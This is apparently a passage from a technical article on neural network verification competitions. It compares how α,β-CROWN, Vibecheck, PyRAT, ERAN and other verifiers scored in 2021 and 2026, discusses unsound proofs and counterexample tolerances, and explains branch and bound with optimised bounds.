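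$$963 \cdot 10 - 86 \cdot 150 = -3{,}270,$$

so it scored zero. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" on those 86, it would have scored about 89 and finished roughly one point ahead of PyRAT, in third place instead of fourth.

When tools disagree, only a valid counterexample can overturn a "proved", so a false "proved" costs nothing as long as nobody finds one.

The clearest example is SobolBox, which only searches for violations. It samples a network's outputs, looks for extreme values near the samples, and reports "proved" if the range it found contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but SobolBox got credit for 204 of them in 2026, including 115 on ACAS Xu. Most are probably true, but they aren't proofs. NNV and its successor n2v also include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so some of their "proved" answers may not be proofs either.

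The results on a benchmark of small vision transformers are more worrying. ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN, the next best verifier, proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases in which a strong attack finds a counterexample, so there was little chance of catching a false proof. ACT scored the full 100 points, which lowered α,β-CROWN's score to 61.5. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but Marabou's similar results from 2023 turned out to be unsound.

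### Counterexamples at the edge

Because of rounding, even a counterexample can be disputed. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the property only when a small tolerance was allowed. This in effect changed the property being checked. A property can be true as written but false once its limits are relaxed, so one tool could correctly prove the original while another correctly refuted the relaxed version.

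For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to meet the precondition exactly. They ran the network on it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and sorted the result:

- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample earns 10 points and refutes any "proved".
- If the output breaks it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the counterexample still earns 10 points but refutes nothing.

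Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn full points, and this seems to have happened on an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 properties. α,β-CROWN reported 34 of them as proved, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 as violated. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, α,β-CROWN must have contradicted each of the other two on at least one property. Nobody got a penalty, probably because the counterexample was within the tolerance, although the published totals don't show which property it was.

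### ERAN in 2021

The scoring was a little different when ERAN took part. Tools lost 100 points for each wrong answer and earned only 1 for a counterexample that a simple attack could find, and the fastest tools got a bonus.

ERAN's entry computed bounds with GPUPoly, tightened them with joint constraints on several neurons, and passed a partly exact encoding to the solver Gurobi. For ACAS Xu it ran only on the CPU. It proved 125 of the 186 properties, found violations of 46, and left 15 unsettled, placing seventh on this benchmark. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, settled 185.

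In the overall scores that Bak and colleagues give, ERAN was 0.9 points behind OVAL, its rival for third place, with one way of subtracting start-up time and 61.6 points ahead with the other. α,β-CROWN won. It found exactly as many violations as ERAN, 177, so the whole difference between them was in the proofs:

| 2021 benchmark | Proved by ERAN | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 125 | 138 |
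| CIFAR10, residual networks | 43 | 58 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional networks from 2020 (unscored) | 107 | 148 |
| CIFAR10, from the Marabou team | 0 | 1 |
| CIFAR10, from the OVAL team | 6 | 12 |
| MNIST, from the ERAN team | 46 | 60 |
| MNIST, fully connected networks | 34 | 49 |
| MNIST, networks with pooling | 51 | 53 |
| Database indexing | 67 | 70 |

Even on the benchmark that ERAN's own team had proposed, α,β-CROWN proved 14 more properties.

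Some of the gap comes from ERAN's careful arithmetic. It used 64-bit numbers, which are up to 16 times slower than 32-bit ones on some graphics cards, and its protection against rounding errors took four times as many operations. Together, these can make ERAN 64 times slower, and the scoring gave no credit for the extra care. ERAN also needed a strong CPU and a strong GPU at once, but the competition's GPU machine had a weak CPU. The team also fixed one sequence of methods for each benchmark, so ERAN sometimes stopped with time left when a method that needed more computation might have worked.

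The organisers recorded no wrong answers from ERAN, compared with 26 from Marabou and 14 from Debona. Tools didn't have to supply counterexamples in 2021, and the organisers counted an answer as wrong only if one tool contradicted all the others. This check was much weaker on problems that few tools could settle, but it was a good one on ACAS Xu, where nearly every ERAN answer had at least four others to compare with.

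### Splitting with cheap bounds

The winning approach in 2021 was branch and bound on fast linear bounds, and it still is. The small network from the earlier sections shows how it works. DeepPoly can't prove that $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$ is at most 2.5, because its upper bound is 3. Branch and bound splits the problem at an unstable neuron and tries again:

1. If $x_3 \le 0$, then $x_5 = 0$, so $x_7 = x_6 \le 0.5x_4 + 1 \le 2$. This case is settled.
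2. If $x_3 \ge 0$, then $x_5 = x_3$, so $x_7 \le x_3 + 0.5x_4 + 1 = 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1 \le 3$. This isn't enough, so the verifier splits the case again at $x_4$.
3. If $x_3 \ge 0$ and $x_4 \le 0$, then $x_7 = x_3 \le 2$.
4. If $x_3 \ge 0$ and $x_4 \ge 0$, then $x_7 = x_3 + x_4 = 2x_1 \le 2$.

Every case is now settled and the property holds. The first case needed no further splitting, and avoiding unnecessary splits keeps the method practical.

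α,β-CROWN improves the bounds in each case by adjusting two sets of numbers, which give it its name. The $\alpha$ values are the slopes of the lower lines for unstable ReLUs. DeepPoly and CROWN choose each slope by a fixed rule, while α,β-CROWN uses gradient ascent to look for slopes that give the best final bound. On the small network, moving the slopes from 1 to 0 raises CROWN's bound on the margin from $-1$ to the true minimum, 1.

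The $\beta$ values account for the splits. In the case $x_3 = x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$, suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on $2x_1 + x_2$. Over the whole input box the minimum is $-3$, at $x_1 = x_2 = -1$, but that point doesn't belong to this case. Since $x_1 + x_2$ is non-negative here, subtracting any non-negative multiple of it can only lower the expression:

$$2x_1 + x_2 \;\ge\; 2x_1 + x_2 - \beta(x_1 + x_2) \quad\text{for every } \beta \ge 0.$$

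With $\beta = 1$ the right-hand side is $x_1$, so the bound is $-1$, which is exact. Every permitted $\beta$ gives a sound bound, and gradient ascent again searches for a $\beta$ that gives a tight one.

Both improvements need only the matrix products of ordinary back-substitution, so a graphics card can process many cases at once. ERAN instead used a solver on the CPU to get tighter bounds for the undivided problem. α,β-CROWN also uses a solver on small networks. Its developers have since added constraints that link several neurons, much as kPoly and PRIMA do. In 2025 they added a step that discards parts of a case already known to be safe. They told Kaulen and colleagues that this step cut the running time by more than half for one kind of control problem.

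In 2021, ERAN ran out of time trying to prove the second ACAS Xu property on a network where it is true, while α,β-CROWN took 64.8 seconds. In 2026, α,β-CROWN took 3.9 seconds on the same problem, though on a newer machine.

Splitting seems to matter more than tight bounds for ACAS Xu, judging by two of the simpler 2026 entries. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen wrote as a baseline, uses the same library and optimised slopes as α,β-CROWN but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Agate, an early prototype by David Shriver, uses only plain intervals but splits the input box into smaller and smaller pieces, and it proved 85. Splitting works especially well here because the networks have only five inputs. It isn't practical to split the input box of an image classifier, which has thousands of inputs, and Agate proved none of the image-classification properties it attempted.

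### The 2026 results

Thirteen tools took part in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems.

| Place | Tool | Proved | Violated | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
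| 8 | n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The penalty totals don't separate false proofs from violations reported without a valid counterexample. Agate probably had the right verdict in most of its 955 penalized cases, but a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. Its penalty count is close to the number of properties that are actually violated, with 661 penalties for 662 violated properties on safeNLP and 46 for 47 on ACAS Xu.

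α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems and got full marks on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. Its team had proposed or helped to propose seven of them, which could have tilted the result. It doesn't seem to have. On those seven, Vibecheck scored slightly more than α,β-CROWN (646 points against 644), and on the other 17 α,β-CROWN got full marks every time.

Vibecheck is a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines methods that other groups had developed over years, including zonotopes, linear bounds with optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming, with its own branch and bound on a graphics card. It settled 92% of the problems and received no penalties.

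PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, is the closest of the three to ERAN. It uses abstract interpretation with several kinds of zonotopes and adds branch and bound, splitting the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ones. Its developers describe it as complete for ReLU networks. On small networks it does about as well as the leading tools, but on TinyImageNet photographs it proved 75 properties, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 139. In 2026 it ran on a machine with a graphics card, so its developers' claim of floating-point soundness may not cover all of these results.

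### How far the tools agree on ACAS Xu

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with 139 proved and 47 violated. Other tools came close: CORA settled 184, and NeuralSAT and nnenum 183 each.

The organisers penalise an answer that loses a disagreement, so counting only accepted answers would exaggerate how often the tools agreed. Leaving out Agate, which had a bug, the other twelve tools gave 2,013 definite answers on ACAS Xu. The organisers accepted 2,009 and penalised four. Three of the penalties went to ACT, on properties that other tools had proved, so ACT must have reported violations that it couldn't support. The fourth went to nnenum, on a property for which seven tools found counterexamples. nnenum's answer may have been a false "proved" or a faulty counterexample, so these twelve tools gave at most one "proved" on ACAS Xu that anyone could refute.

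The counterexamples confirm the 47 violations. For the 139 proofs, the main evidence is agreement between tools, and it is fairly strong. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT and nnenum each proved all 139. Their results are only partly independent, because NeuralSAT takes its bounds from the same library as α,β-CROWN, and Vibecheck and nnenum come from the same developers. That still leaves three separate groups using different methods, and none of the tools that search for counterexamples found a valid one for any of the 139.

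ACAS Xu is now too easy to separate the best verifiers. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen made some of its problems harder for another 2026 benchmark, ReluSplitter. They rewrote the networks so that stable neurons became unstable, without changing what the networks compute. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 problems in that benchmark, and PyRAT settled 94.

### Verifiers without their developers' tuning

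The competition shows what tools can do when their own developers choose the settings for each benchmark, but a typical user doesn't have that help. Matthias König and colleagues took the user's point of view in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (2024). They compared verifiers on local robustness, using 79 networks with 100 properties each, and found that different tools did best on different problems. Running several tools can therefore settle more properties than running the best one alone.

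The 2026 results show the same pattern on a smaller scale, even with tuning. On a benchmark of robustly trained image classifiers, Vibecheck found a counterexample that every other tool missed, while α,β-CROWN proved several properties that no other tool could. On a malware benchmark with 150 problems, SuperSimple settled 149 without splitting, one more than Vibecheck.
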